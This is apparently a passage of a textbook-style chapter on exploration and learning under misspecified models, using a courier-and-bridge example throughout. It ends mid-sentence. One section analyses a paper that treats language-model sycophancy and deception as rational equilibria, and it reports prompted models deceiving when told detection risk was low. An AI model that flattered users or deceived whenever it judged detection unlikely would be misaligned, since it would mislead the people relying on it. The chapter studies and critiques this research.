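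Thompson sampling takes much less computation. Each morning the courier draws one value of p at random from the current belief and acts as if it were true. With Beta(15, 7), the drawn value exceeds 0.70 about 45% of the time, so the courier crosses with probability of about 45%. This equals the probability, under the courier's current belief, that crossing is better. As data accumulate, the draws cluster around the true chance and the courier experiments less.

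Russo and colleagues compare Thompson sampling with *ε-greedy* exploration, which usually takes the action that looks best but sometimes picks one at random. In their example, the agent has tried two actions a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third only five times, with two successes. Thompson sampling chooses the first with a probability of about 0.82, the second about 0 and the third about 0.18. Random exploration tries the second as often as the third, although the second has almost no chance of being the best. In their simulations of three actions with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, an agent that always took the action that looked best sometimes settled permanently on an inferior one, while Thompson sampling learned to pick the best.

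*Optimism* means valuing each option at the high end of what the data allow. Under Beta(15, 7), there is about a 5% chance that p is above 0.83, so an optimistic courier might value crossing at 8.3 and keep crossing. If the bridge is worse than that, the closures will bring the estimate down. Selection still favours overestimates, but optimism uses them deliberately, because acting on an overestimate gives the agent the data to correct it. Standard versions slowly raise the estimate of an option the agent has neglected, so that an early run of bad luck doesn't rule it out permanently.

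Neither shortcut accounts for how many trips are left, so both may experiment on the courier's last day. They also ignore actions whose only benefit is information. Suppose the authority will reveal the value of p for a fee of 5. Knowing p would add about 0.30 to the expected reward of each later trip, so a planner with more than 16 trips left would pay. A Thompson sampler would never pay, because it acts each day as if p were already known.

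Exploration is harder when an environment can change or hide rare effects. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that an agent that explores at random, with a probability that falls over time, may never discover something that appears only at ever longer intervals. Unlike Thompson sampling, optimism has guarantees only in a restricted set of environments. Two other agents, BayesExp and Inq, explore when they expect to learn enough, which they measure by how much they expect their beliefs to change.

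### When exploration is a mistake

All of this assumes that the agent survives its experiments. Suppose a test crossing could end the courier's career, and with it all future rewards. Even a test that revealed p exactly would raise the expected reward per trip only from 7 to 7.30. If c is the chance that the test ends everything, the test is worth making only if

(1 − c) × 7.30 > 7

so c must be below about 4%, ignoring the reward of the test trip itself. A real crossing reveals far less than the exact value of p, so the acceptable risk is much smaller. Repetition makes things worse, since twenty crossings with a risk of 1% each have an 18% chance of ending in disaster.

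Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes such cases by assuming *ergodicity*, meaning that the agent can always get from any state to any other. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption and study agents that are *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in every computable environment their expected future reward approaches the best still achievable from their current state. To guarantee this, an agent has to keep trying everything, because an untried sequence of actions might lead to something better. They prove that any given event then either happens or eventually becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated", since a capable agent in a dangerous world normally has some way to destroy itself.

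The proof assumes that no course of action leads to nearly maximal rewards forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. It also depends on an odd feature of asymptotic optimality, which compares the agent with the best policy *from its present position*, so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as optimal. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to demand this guarantee, but it doesn't show that every agent that explores will come to harm. A courier who plans with a sensible prior would refuse the dangerous test and accept the risk of never learning that the bridge was better.

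Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves its exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of handing over control falls to zero. In a simple environment with traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents. The guarantee is relative to the mentor's performance, so the mentor has to know how to avoid the traps.

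### Was it the model or the decision rule?

Suppose an agent has done badly for so long that bad luck can't explain it. Its model may be wrong, but it may also have a good model and use it badly. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, a paper from September 2026 that is still under review, define the two parts of the loss exactly. Take the agent's decision rule, including its method of search and its computing budget, and imagine giving it a perfect model. Let J be the expected total reward in the environment, J* the best achievable, π̂ the policy that the rule produces with the learned model, and π° the policy it would produce with the perfect one. Then

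J* − J(π̂) = [J* − J(π°)] + [J(π°) − J(π̂)] = A + W

A is the loss that would remain with a perfect model, so it comes from the decision rule. W is the change in loss caused by the model's errors. It can be negative, because an error may lead a poor decision rule to a better action.

Zhu and colleagues prove that an agent can't distinguish A from W using its ordinary experience. In a version of their construction set in another town, a delivery program compares a towpath with a bridge and never considers the ferry. The ferry always gives a reward of 10 and the towpath 0. The program's model predicts 0 for every route, and the program breaks ties in favour of the towpath, so it takes the towpath every day and earns 0, which is 10 less per trip than the ferry would give.

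If the bridge is always open, a perfect model would have led the program to cross and earn 10, so the model caused the whole loss. If the bridge is always closed, a perfect model would have changed nothing, and the loss came from ignoring the ferry. If the bridge is open 65% of the time, W is 6.5 and A is 3.5. In all three cases, the program's records show the towpath and a reward of 0 every day, and its model is perfectly accurate about the only route it takes. Without further evidence, any estimate of A may be wrong by 5 or more. More days on the towpath wouldn't help, but repeatedly sending a courier to the bridge would. AdaWM faces the same limit when it chooses what to update.

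A small prediction error doesn't rule out the model as the source of the loss either. Zhu and colleagues describe a badly designed decision rule that switches from the best action to a worthless one if the model raises one irrelevant reward from zero to any positive number. However small that error is, W equals the entire loss.

### Acting only on a large enough advantage

Because blame is so hard to assign, Zhu and colleagues replace the question with one that evidence can answer: is a proposed change of behaviour better than what the agent does now? Let S be the advantage that the agent estimates by simulating both behaviours in its model. Let ξ be a bound on the error from using a limited number of simulations, and B a bound on how far the model's errors could distort the comparison. The agent adopts the change only if

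S − B − ξ > 0

If S exceeds ξ but B is too large, the change looks promising and the agent gathers evidence about the model. If S doesn't exceed ξ, the agent neither accepts nor rejects the change.

Suppose the courier normally takes the ring road and puts the chance of an open bridge at 0.75. The predicted advantage of crossing is 0.5. The calculation needs no simulation, so ξ is zero. If the estimated chance could be wrong by 0.10, B is 1, which exceeds the predicted advantage, so the courier stays on the ring road. To get B below 0.5, the courier has to know the chance to within 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, gives about 740 observations for this at 95% confidence. If the predicted advantage were half as large, the courier would need about 2,950. Zhu and colleagues prove that any test that reliably accepts good changes and rejects bad ones needs a number of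 observations that grows with the inverse square of the advantage.

Over several steps, the bound grows as it does in the simulation lemma. For a task of 12 steps with known rewards between 0 and 1, a model that misplaces up to 1% of the probability at each step gives B = 12 × 11 × 0.01 = 1.32. A change with a predicted advantage of 1 would not pass because it falls below this bound, although the total reward can reach 12.

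The rule is meant for deciding whether to adopt a change, but the agent still needs a way to get the evidence. The courier has to cross the bridge, unless someone else reports on it. When mistakes do little harm, the exploration methods above lose much less than 740 days of caution would. The rule makes more sense when the agent can safely check the model and a bad change would do serious harm.

Zhu and colleagues first tested these ideas in small artificial worlds with 16 states and four actions. They built 400 pairs of cases that shared the same model and past experience but differed in one untried action. Past experience alone identified the cause of the loss 50.25% of the time, which is about chance. With enough targeted trials, accuracy reached 100%. Across 11,520 proposed changes, accepting every predicted improvement led to harmful changes in 5.10% of cases, while using the rule reduced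 this to 0.30%. One check of the whole model used 664 real observations and was enough for 200 later decisions, which would otherwise have needed 350,400 observations.

These worlds were small enough to sample every action in every state, which is impossible in most real environments. With little data, the strict version of the rule could also block every change. Collecting evidence where a decision depended on it didn't always work better than collecting it evenly.

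Zhu and colleagues then tried the rule on language models that call software tools. An agent built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or Qwen3-8B proposed a tool call, a separate world model, Qwen-AgentWorld, produced a revision, and the rule determined whether to accept it. They estimated B from the 20% of requests set aside for calibration and tested the rule on the rest. They report that, averaged over three benchmarks, the success rate rose from 63.5% for the agent alone to 91.6% with the rule for Llama, and from 74.0% to 92.0% for Qwen3. Accepting every revision gave about 51% for both.

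The figures for the BFCL v4 benchmark don't fit this description of the test. With Llama, accepting every revision produced a correct call on 22.5% of requests. Given the same revisions, Dual-Frontier accepted them on 55.6% of requests and kept the agent's own call on the other 44.4%. If it accepted every correct revision and every call it kept was right, it would have succeeded on 66.9% of requests, but the paper reports 78.1%. The Qwen3 figures have the same problem. So do the figures for a simpler rule in the comparison, which accepted 99.5% of Llama's revisions and could have reached at most 23.0%, against a reported 35.1%. Either the rules didn't all use the same revisions or some of the numbers are wrong. Until that is resolved, the results from the small artificial worlds are better evidence for the method.

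The statistical guarantee for the calibrated rule limits the share of *all* requests on which the agent accepts a change that doesn't help. If the limit is 5% and the agent accepts changes on only 5% of requests, the guarantee would hold even if every accepted change were harmful. The guarantee also assumes that the calibration requests resemble later ones, which is reasonable within a benchmark but less so when an agent moves to a new task.

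### Training a model on its own predictions

An older approach, *hallucinated replay*, changes how the model learns from outcomes. Erik Talvitie introduced it in 2014 to deal with compounding error. Ordinary training starts only from real states. Hallucinated replay runs the model and the environment side by side with the same actions, then trains the model to predict the real next state from its own mistaken prediction of the current state, so that it learns to recover from its errors.

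*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) illustrates this with a simple shooting game. A spaceship fires at three targets, each with a small bullseye that moves back and forth. The model's only input is the current picture, which doesn't show which way a bullseye in the centre is moving. A model with the lowest possible one-step error gets the bullseye wrong and produces a picture that never occurs in the game. Its next prediction starts from that picture and is worse, and after a few steps whole targets disappear. Another model can make exactly the same errors when given real pictures and still be useful for planning, because it returns to sensible pictures after a mistake.

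Talvitie proves that, in an environment without randomness, a model's error when predicting from its own predictions limits the error in value more tightly than its one-step error does. The proof covers rollouts whose actions don't depend on the state. In the game with moving bullseyes, planning with conventionally trained models failed, while hallucinated training produced a good policy. When the bullseyes stayed still and a perfect model was available, one of the conventional methods did better.

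Hallucinated training works poorly when outcomes are random, for the same reason that one closure is weak evidence about a forecast's accuracy. Suppose a perfect model of a coin toss samples tails, while the real coin lands heads and stays there. The training penalizes the model for continuing to predict tails, although the model made no mistake. The training in the two-tunnel example had the same flaw.

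Training can also become unstable. If a target has disappeared from the model's predicted image but is still in the real one, the model learns that targets can appear spontaneously, which causes new errors in the next round. When Talvitie used a single model for every step, performance collapsed as the training rollouts got longer, even though a perfect model was available. Using a separate model for each step ahead prevented this, and keeping the training rollouts short also helped in practice.

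Later researchers have mostly tried to limit the damage from such errors. Zhu and colleagues cite Janner and colleagues (2019) for short rollouts and Yu and colleagues (2020) for pessimism about uncertain predictions. Work from 2026 includes models trained to predict the distant future with more uncertainty, and WorldEvolver, which revises its prediction memory while in use. Value-equivalent models such as MuZero's avoid part of the problem because they don't have to reproduce the picture.

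## Learning from outcomes when every available model is wrong

The wind-dependent bridge is open on 75% of days overall, but the courier considers only two hypotheses: that the chance of it being open is always 0.65, or that it is always 0.90. Neither is true, so guarantees that require the true model to be among the agent's hypotheses don't apply. The courier's belief still moves in a predictable direction. The statistician Robert Berk worked out in 1966 where such beliefs end up.

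### Belief settles on the closest hypotheses

The result needs a measure of closeness. Suppose the real source of the data gives outcome y the probability P(y), and a hypothesis gives it Q(y). The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the hypothesis from the source is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [ P(y) / Q(y) ]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average extra log loss per observation from predicting with a hypothesis Q instead of the true probabilities P. It is zero only when P and Q agree on every outcome, and infinite when Q rules out something that can happen. Swapping P and Q usually changes the result, so the divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

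The divergence from the true rate of 0.75 is 0.033 bits for the hypothesis 0.65 and 0.133 bits for 0.90. Suppose the courier hears on the radio every morning whether the bridge is open. Each report adds 0.1 bits on average to the log odds in favour of 0.65. The odds double about every ten days, and after a hundred days they have typically grown a thousandfold.

Berk's theorem applies when observations are drawn independently from one fixed source. If the prior gives some weight to the best hypotheses and their neighbours, a Bayesian agent's belief concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from that source, even if every hypothesis is false. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026), a review of the economics literature, gives a version in which the total weight on any set of hypotheses whose divergence exceeds the minimum by at least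 a fixed gap shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by that gap. The proof uses the law of large numbers to show that each hypothesis's average log loss approaches its expected value. Bayes' rule then turns a steady difference in average log loss into exponentially growing odds in favour of the better hypothesis.

An agent's belief may never settle on one hypothesis when two fit the outcomes equally well on average, as 0.65 and 0.90 did for a bridge with a true chance of about 0.794. Berk's example is a fair coin with two hypotheses, which put the chance of heads at 0.25 and 0.75.

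The closest hypothesis can also be a bad one to act on. For this courier, the closest is 0.65, which favours the ring road even though crossing is worth 0.5 more on average. The hypothesis 0.90 leads to the right choice, although its divergence from the truth is four times as large. This can happen because divergence, like log loss, ignores the rewards. A courier who starts with equal weights crosses at first but switches to the ring road after about twenty typical reports, and further data entrench the mistake.

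### When actions decide which data arrive

Radio reports arrive whatever the courier does, but most agents learn about an action mainly by taking it, so a false belief about an action they avoid can go uncorrected. Economists describe this with the concept of *self-confirming equilibrium*, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine developed in 1993. In such an equilibrium, each agent's behaviour is optimal given its beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts them, but the beliefs may still be wrong about actions nobody takes. The courier who gave up on a good bridge after two early closures was in this position, even though one of that courier's hypotheses was true.

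A *Berk–Nash equilibrium*, which Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016, allows for an agent that has no true hypothesis at all. Let σ(a) be the share of the time that the agent takes action a, and let P(·|a) and Q_θ(·|a) be the probabilities of its outcomes in the environment and under hypothesis θ. The behaviour σ is an equilibrium if there is a belief such that

- every action the agent takes is optimal given the belief, and
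- the belief gives weight only to hypotheses that minimize Σ σ(a) D( P(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a) ).

The sum weights each action's misfit by how often the agent takes that action, so which hypothesis fits best depends on the agent's behaviour. That behaviour depends in turn on what the agent believes. At an equilibrium, the agent's beliefs lead to behaviour under which those beliefs fit best.

In one example, heavy use of a bridge leads to repairs. The bridge is open with probability 0.9 − 0.3x, where x is the share of recent trips that used it, but the courier believes this probability is constant. The average reward per trip is 7 + 2x − 3x².

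| Share of trips over the bridge | Chance that it is open | Value of one crossing | Average reward per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 9 | 7.00 |
| 1/3 | 0.80 | 8 | 7.33 |
| 2/3 | 0.70 | 7 | 7.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 6 | 6.00 |

In one equilibrium, x = 2/3 and the bridge is open on 70% of days. The best-fitting constant is therefore 0.70, crossing seems to be worth as much as the ring road, and the courier has no reason to change the mixture. In the other equilibrium, x = 0. The courier believes that the chance is at most 0.70 and never tests it, although the unused bridge is open on 90% of days. Both equilibria yield 7 per trip. Crossing on a third of trips would yield 7.33. But a courier who did so would find the bridge open on 80% of days, conclude that crossing is worth 8 and start crossing every day, because the constant-probability model cannot represent how each extra crossing makes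 the others worse.

The equilibrium the courier reaches depends on how the courier explores. A greedy courier who starts with an estimate of 0.75 crosses every day, which lowers the chance to 0.60. Once the estimate drops below 0.70, the courier stops crossing, gets no more data and never sees the bridge recover. A courier who uses Thompson sampling still crosses occasionally, sees some of the recovery and tends towards x = 2/3. Exploration therefore keeps this courier from always taking the ring road, but it doesn't raise the long-run reward.

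Daily radio reports would also rule out the equilibrium at x = 0, because they would reveal that the unused bridge is nearly always open. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) proves a general result of this kind, that more informative feedback shrinks the set of actions that can persist in equilibrium in games whose players distrust their own models.

Learning can also lead an agent away from a good choice it has already made. Esponda and Pouzo describe a model by Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack in which a worker is overconfident. Suppose the worker's average output is

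(ability + effort) × return

and an effort of a costs a²/2, so the best effort equals the return. The true ability is 1 and the true return 2, but the worker is certain that the ability is 2. At the best effort of 2, output averages 6. With an ability of 2, that would mean a return of 6/4 = 1.5, so the worker cuts effort to 1.5. Output falls to 5, which suggests a return of only 1.43. The process ends with effort and the believed return both at about 1.41, and the worker's net payoff has fallen from 4 to 3.83. Every estimate along the way is the best fit to the latest data. The only mistake is the one belief that the worker never revises.

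### Settling down, or cycling

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if an agent settles on a single action, that action must be a Berk–Nash equilibrium, provided the chances of each outcome depend only on the current action. For the bridge that wears out, those chances depend on past use, so the calculation above does not follow from their theorems. It applies the definition of equilibrium to an agent that crosses a steady share of the time.

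An agent can fail to reach an equilibrium or can drift away from one. A single action is stable in a strong sense if the agent settles on it with high probability from every starting belief close to the best-fitting ones. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack showed in 2021 that an action is stable in this sense if and only if it is the only optimal action under *every* best-fitting belief. Suppose a courier takes the ring road and has never tried the bridge, which has a fixed 0.80 chance of being open. Taking the ring road fails the condition, because data from the ring road fit all beliefs about the bridge equally well, including those that favour crossing. A pessimistic courier may stay on the ring road for ever, but an optimistic one with the same records will leave it.

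Some agents never settle on one choice. The standard example comes from a 1991 paper by Yaw Nyarko, in which a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price is better, with average revenue of 68 rather than 20. The monopolist believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, with an intercept between 33 and 40 and a slope between 3 and 3.5. The true line has an intercept of 42 and a slope of 4, both outside those ranges.

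While the monopolist charges 2, the best-fitting line in the allowed range predicts sales of 10 at the high price. That would bring in 100, so the monopolist raises the price. Actual sales at the high price are 2, which shifts the best fit to steeper lines. These predict revenue of 54 to 60 at the low price, so the monopolist lowers it again. The price never settles because neither price is an equilibrium by itself. The share of periods spent at each price does settle, and the monopolist charges the high price in one period out of 36. Each of those periods loses 48 in revenue, so the wrong model costs 1.33 per period on average.

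A very small error in the model can be enough to lead belief to the wrong answer. In an example that Esponda and Pouzo take from Frick, Iijima and Ishii, an agent learns about its own ability by making an effort and seeing whether it succeeds. Suppose the chance of success is

effort × ability + 0.31

but the agent takes the last number to be 0.30. Its ability is really 0.2, and the only other value it considers is 0.6. As the agent becomes surer of the truth, it sees less point in testing itself and reduces its effort. At an effort of 0.02 the true chance of success is 0.314. An ability of 0.2 predicts 0.304 and an ability of 0.6 predicts 0.312, so the data now favour the wrong answer. Belief in the true ability is therefore unstable, while belief in the higher one is stable. A smaller error in the base rate would only mean that the reversal happens at a lower effort.

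### Thompson sampling among wrong models

If one of its candidate models is correct, a Thompson sampler keeps acting on that model occasionally and eventually does nearly as well as possible. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyzes an agent that has two models, both wrong. Each model implies that one of two actions is best. The result depends on which model diverges less from the data that each action produces.

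Suppose an agent chooses between two actions using two models, both wrong. If the same model fits better under both actions, the agent's belief converges to it, and the agent does well only if that model recommends the better action. If the models recommend different actions and each fits better than the other on data from the action it recommends, the agent eventually settles on one of them. Which one depends on the prior and on chance in the early outcomes. If each model instead fits worse on data from the action it recommends, belief never converges, because whenever one model gains weight, the agent acts on it more often, and the resulting data fit the other model better.

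Dai and colleagues illustrate this with a monopolist who misjudges how sensitive customers are to price. Suppose true demand is 15 − 2p at price p, and the monopolist's two models are 12 − p and 8 − p. The best price is 6 under the high-demand model and 4 under the low-demand model. At a price of 6, the models predict sales of 6 and 2, and actual sales average 3, which is closer to the low-demand model. At a price of 4, they predict 8 and 4, and actual sales average 7, which is closer to the high-demand model. Sales at each price therefore support the model that favors the other price. With these numbers the support is equally strong in both cases, so the monopolist charges each price half the time in the long run. Revenue averages 23, although always charging 4 would bring in 28.

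Overestimating price sensitivity can instead lock the monopolist into one price. If true demand is 15 − p and the models are 24 − 2p and 16 − 2p, the best prices under the models are again 6 and 4, but each model now fits demand better than the other at its own best price. A monopolist who settles on 4 keeps earning 44 per period and never learns that 6 would earn 54.

Dai and colleagues also study longer lists of models and give conditions under which the agent's belief keeps moving among all of them. These conditions get harder to meet as the list grows. When the list is long, they expect belief to settle on one model or keep moving among a few.

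### Epistemic Traps

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this theory to explain why language models flatter users, make up facts and deceive. It presents such behaviour as a rational response to a wrong model of the world and describes it as a structural necessity, but its theorems support a narrower conclusion.

The theorem on *sycophancy*, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, concerns an agent with two actions, agreeing and being honest. People approve of agreement with probability p_S and of honesty with probability p_H. The agent's model has a single number θ. It assumes that agreement wins approval with probability θ and honesty with probability 1−θ, so it can't represent a world where people usually approve of both. If the agent agrees a share s of the time, the best-fitting value is

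θ = s p_S + (1−s)(1−p_H)

and the agent prefers to agree when θ is above one half.

Suppose people approve of honesty 80% of the time (p_H = 0.8) and of agreement 60% of the time (p_S = 0.6). An agent that always agrees learns that agreement wins approval 60% of the time (θ = 0.6). It concludes that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. An agent that is always honest learns θ = 0.2 and stays honest. Both behaviours are equilibria even though honesty wins approval more often, so p_H > p_S is not enough to guarantee honesty. The theorem shows that honesty is the only possible long-run behaviour when p_H is above one half and p_S is below it.

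Xu and colleagues report that when both probabilities are below one half, there is no equilibrium and the agent cycles. The claim that there is no equilibrium is true only of equilibria in a single action. If p_S is 0.3 and p_H is 0.4, agreeing a third of the time gives θ = 0.5, which makes the agent indifferent. Agreeing at that rate is therefore a Berk–Nash equilibrium, just as the courier's share of two thirds is.

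Another theorem treats deception as a gamble. With the payoffs from Xu and colleagues' experiment, successful deception scores 100, detected deception scores −100 and honesty scores 10, so deception is worthwhile if the chance of detection is below 0.45. The agent's estimate of that chance can only fall within a fixed interval. Whatever the real risk, the agent always deceives if the whole interval is below 0.45 and never deceives if the whole interval is above it.

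If the interval includes values on both sides of 0.45 and the real risk is above it, the theorem classes deception as *rationalizable*, meaning it belongs to a set of actions that the data from those actions could justify. Xu and colleagues call this case brittle alignment. But rationalizability can only rule behaviour out. It doesn't show that the remaining behaviour will last. A Bayesian agent that kept deceiving would keep learning how often it is detected, until its estimate of the risk settled above 0.45 and it stopped deceiving.

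These theorems hold for the agents they describe, but the experiments leave it largely open whether language models are such agents. Xu and colleagues tested six language models released in 2024 and 2025. They put the results of recent choices into the prompt, ten at a time, for 50 steps, without training the models, and repeated each setting ten times. In the sycophancy test, the models were almost always honest when people usually approved of honesty and disapproved of agreement. When both approval rates were high, the results varied widely, and when both were low, the models switched most often. These results fit the theorem. But a model that repeated any approved answer and switched after each disapproval would also switch most often when both rates were low, so the switching doesn't show that these models hold the one-number belief.

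In the deception test, Xu and colleagues set the models' beliefs through instructions in the prompt. Models told to be overconfident deceived almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain, and models told to be pessimistic almost never did, even when there was no risk. The test shows that instructions about risk can outweigh the results of the last ten choices, but not that ordinary training gives a language model a belief about detection that evidence can't change.

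Xu and colleagues recommend building agents that cannot form the beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. This works in their model because the designer already knows which action is unsafe. It also prevents the agent from learning in that area. For example, a courier who can't believe that a bridge has more than a 0.60 chance of being safe will never cross one, even when it is safe.

### Checking the model and adding to it

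In Esponda and Pouzo's theory, the agent's class of models is fixed, and the agent never suspects that the class is wrong. A real agent can test it by simulating data from its fitted model and comparing them with the data it has, which statisticians call a *posterior predictive check*. After 200 typical days on the wind-dependent bridge, the courier with two hypotheses is almost certain that the probability of the bridge being open is 0.65. That hypothesis predicts about 130 open days, with a standard deviation of about 7, but the bridge was open on 150. A gap of three standard deviations is good evidence that neither hypothesis is true, which the courier could not learn from Bayes' rule alone.

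A check can reveal only the kind of mismatch it tests for. Suppose the courier adds 0.75 to the list. If windy days come at random, the sequence of open and closed days looks exactly like independent draws with that probability, so no test of totals or streaks will find a fault. The courier has to compare calm days with windy ones, which requires already suspecting that wind matters. The steady courier at x = 2/3 would also pass, because a constant 0.70 is exactly right at that level of use.

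Running many checks makes false alarms more likely. Twenty independent checks at the usual 5% level have a 64% chance of rejecting a correct model at least once. A failed check also doesn't show whether the error affects any decision, so a courier might spend months improving forecasts of the boats under the bridge without making better decisions. According to Dai and colleagues, Giacomo Lanzani showed in 2025 that an agent that knows its models may be wrong can still cycle instead of settling into stable behaviour.

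The obvious response to a failed check is to add models to the class. For the courier, a model with separate probabilities for calm and windy days predicts better than a constant 0.75 by about 0.24 bits per day. Even if it starts with only a millionth of the total weight, it typically overtakes the constant model in about three months, plus the time needed to learn its two probabilities. By the log-loss bound, including such unlikely models worsens prediction very little. However, a larger class requires more data and computation. Ten yes-or-no causes have 1,024 combinations, so a thousand trips provide only about one observation per combination, and the courier has exchanged model bias for estimation error.

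A larger model class doesn't help if the agent's behaviour never produces the data needed to tell its members apart. Suppose the courier at x = 2/3 now considers models in which the chance depends on x. A constant 0.70 fits the records, but so do the true formula (0.9 − 0.3x) and 1 − 0.45x, because all three give 0.70 at x = 2/3. To separate them, the courier has to vary the share of crossings, for example by spending one long spell at a third and another at two thirds. The true chances at those shares are 0.80 and 0.70, and each spell needs about 150 crossings for the difference to be twice its typical sampling error. A courier who considers only constant probabilities has no reason to run this experiment, so it has to widen the class first.

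### Learning more slowly on purpose

Another approach keeps the class and changes the updating. *Tempered* Bayesian updating raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

new weight ∝ old weight × P(data | hypothesis)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule. With η = 0.5, two hundred trips change the courier's belief only as much as one hundred would under Bayes' rule.

Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, show a case where a smaller η helps. They simulated regression problems in which the models assumed equal noise at every point but the real noise varied. As the data grew, standard Bayesian updating shifted its weight to worse models with more terms. This can happen because a mixture of bad models may predict better than any single model in the class. The log-loss bound still holds for the mixture, but the individual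 models can be far from the truth. A smaller η keeps more of the prior's preference for simple models. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η from the data by testing how well a model drawn at random from the tempered belief predicts the next observation.

Tempering doesn't help when the best hypothesis in the class leads to harmful choices. With η = 0.5, the courier whose only hypotheses are 0.65 and 0.90 still moves to the ring road and stays there, but after about forty reports instead of twenty. Scaling all the evidence by the same factor doesn't change which hypothesis is closest to the truth. If the class does contain the truth, the courier needs twice as many trips to become equally sure of it. Choosing η from the data also requires repeating the calculation for each candidate value. The regression experiments used data that didn't depend on anyone's actions.

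### Which wrong models persist

Agents can also abandon a wrong model because others do better with a different one. Drew Fudenberg and Giacomo Lanzani (2023), in *Which Misspecifications Persist?*, study a population in which each generation learns from the data of the one before, and models that lead to better results spread. Occasionally, some agents adopt a wider class of models that fits the existing data better. A wrong model can persist if the better-fitting one leads to worse actions.

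Suppose the bridge is open on 75% of days, but rare, serious accidents lower the average value of crossing to 5.5. None of the couriers' models includes accidents. The established couriers' models also rule out any chance above 0.65 that the bridge is open, so they value crossing at 6.5 and take the ring road for 7. A newcomer whose model allows any chance fits the radio reports better with an estimate of 0.75, so the newcomer values crossing at 7.5, takes the bridge and gets 5.5 on average. The newcomer's model dies out, and each of the established couriers' two errors helps the other persist. If engineers later make the bridge safe, the established couriers will keep avoiding it until someone with a model that allows chances above 0.65 tries it again.

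Selecting models by their results can remove even a correct model when agents affect one another. In *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, He and Libgober (2020) let two groups with different models meet in pairs and play a game. In some games, agents who wrongly think that the outcome depends only on their own move do better than agents with a correct model. Their error commits them to a course of action, and opponents who understand the game adapt to it. He and Libgober also find that a wrong model may do badly while few agents hold it and well once many do, because its holders then learn from different data. A small trial of a new model can therefore be misleading about how it would perform if everyone used it.

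## How to choose when the model is known to be incomplete

An agent that knows its models leave something out can allow for this in its choices, even if it can't say what is missing. Suppose the courier knows only that the chance that the bridge is open lies between 0.60 and 0.90. Crossing is worth between 6 and 9, and the ring road is worth 7. A Bayesian courier whose belief has a mean of 0.75 values crossing at 7.5 and crosses, but a courier who judges each route by its worst case values crossing at 6 and takes the ring road.

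Either courier can be wrong. If the true chance is 0.60, the Bayesian loses 1 per trip. If it is 0.85, the cautious courier loses 1.5 per trip. *Minimax regret*, another cautious rule, compares these possible losses instead of the values. Crossing can lose at most 1 per trip and the ring road at most 2, so a courier using this rule would cross. A cautious courier's choice therefore depends on whether the aim is to avoid low rewards or to avoid falling far short of the best route.

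In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. *Risk* means knowing the probabilities but not the outcome, as when the courier knows that the chance is 0.65. *Ambiguity* means not knowing how much weight to give each of several models. *Misspecification* means that a model's probabilities are wrong in some unknown way, as when every model leaves out the wind. They warn that considering only best guesses ignores bad possibilities, while considering only bad outcomes can lead to extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions.

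### Worst-case choice over a credal set

A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that an agent uses when it can't justify a single one. Under the *maximin* rule, an agent with credal set C values action a at

V(a) = min over P in C of E_P[reward from a]

and picks the action with the highest value. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule its standard axioms in 1989. Economists describe uncertainty to which an agent can't attach probabilities as *Knightian*, after Frank Knight.

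The credal set alone determines how cautious the agent is. For crossing, only the lower end matters, so a range of 0.60 to 0.61 leads to the same choice as a range of 0.60 to 0.90. If the range comes from sampling error, more data will narrow it. If the bridge was open on 75% of recorded days, the courier needs about 290 days of records before the lower end of the usual 95% interval reaches 0.70. If the range reflects something that can't be learned from the records, such as next year's repair schedule, more data may not narrow it at all.

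For longer tasks, a *robust Markov decision process* gives each state and action a set of possible transition probabilities, 𝒫(s, a). The agent plans as though an adversary picked the worst member of the set at every step:

V(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of E_P[ r + γV(s′) ]

The effects of the adversary's choices accumulate over steps, so an allowance that looks modest for one step can greatly reduce the value of a long plan. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99 per day, allowing for a 1% daily chance that the courier's endless contract stops roughly halves the contract's value.

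Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that most learning methods for these processes centre the sets on a simulator and train the agent in that simulator. This protects against moderate differences between the simulator and the world. It doesn't help when nobody can simulate the world well enough, so the agent has to learn from it directly.

### A penalty for departing from a reference model

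A credal set draws a sharp line between the models that count and those that don't. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, study a decision maker who has one approximate model and fears that the data come from a disturbed version of it. They limit the disturbances by relative entropy, another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and relate the resulting rules to maximin. In the version with a penalty, which Hansen and Sargent introduced in 2001, the agent has a reference model q and values an action at

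V(a) = min over p of { E_p[reward from a] + λ D(p‖q) }

One can picture an adversary who picks p to lower the agent's reward but has to pay λ for each unit of divergence from q. A low λ makes the agent cautious. As λ grows without limit, the value approaches the ordinary expected value under q. For a courier whose reference model puts the chance at 0.75, the minimum is

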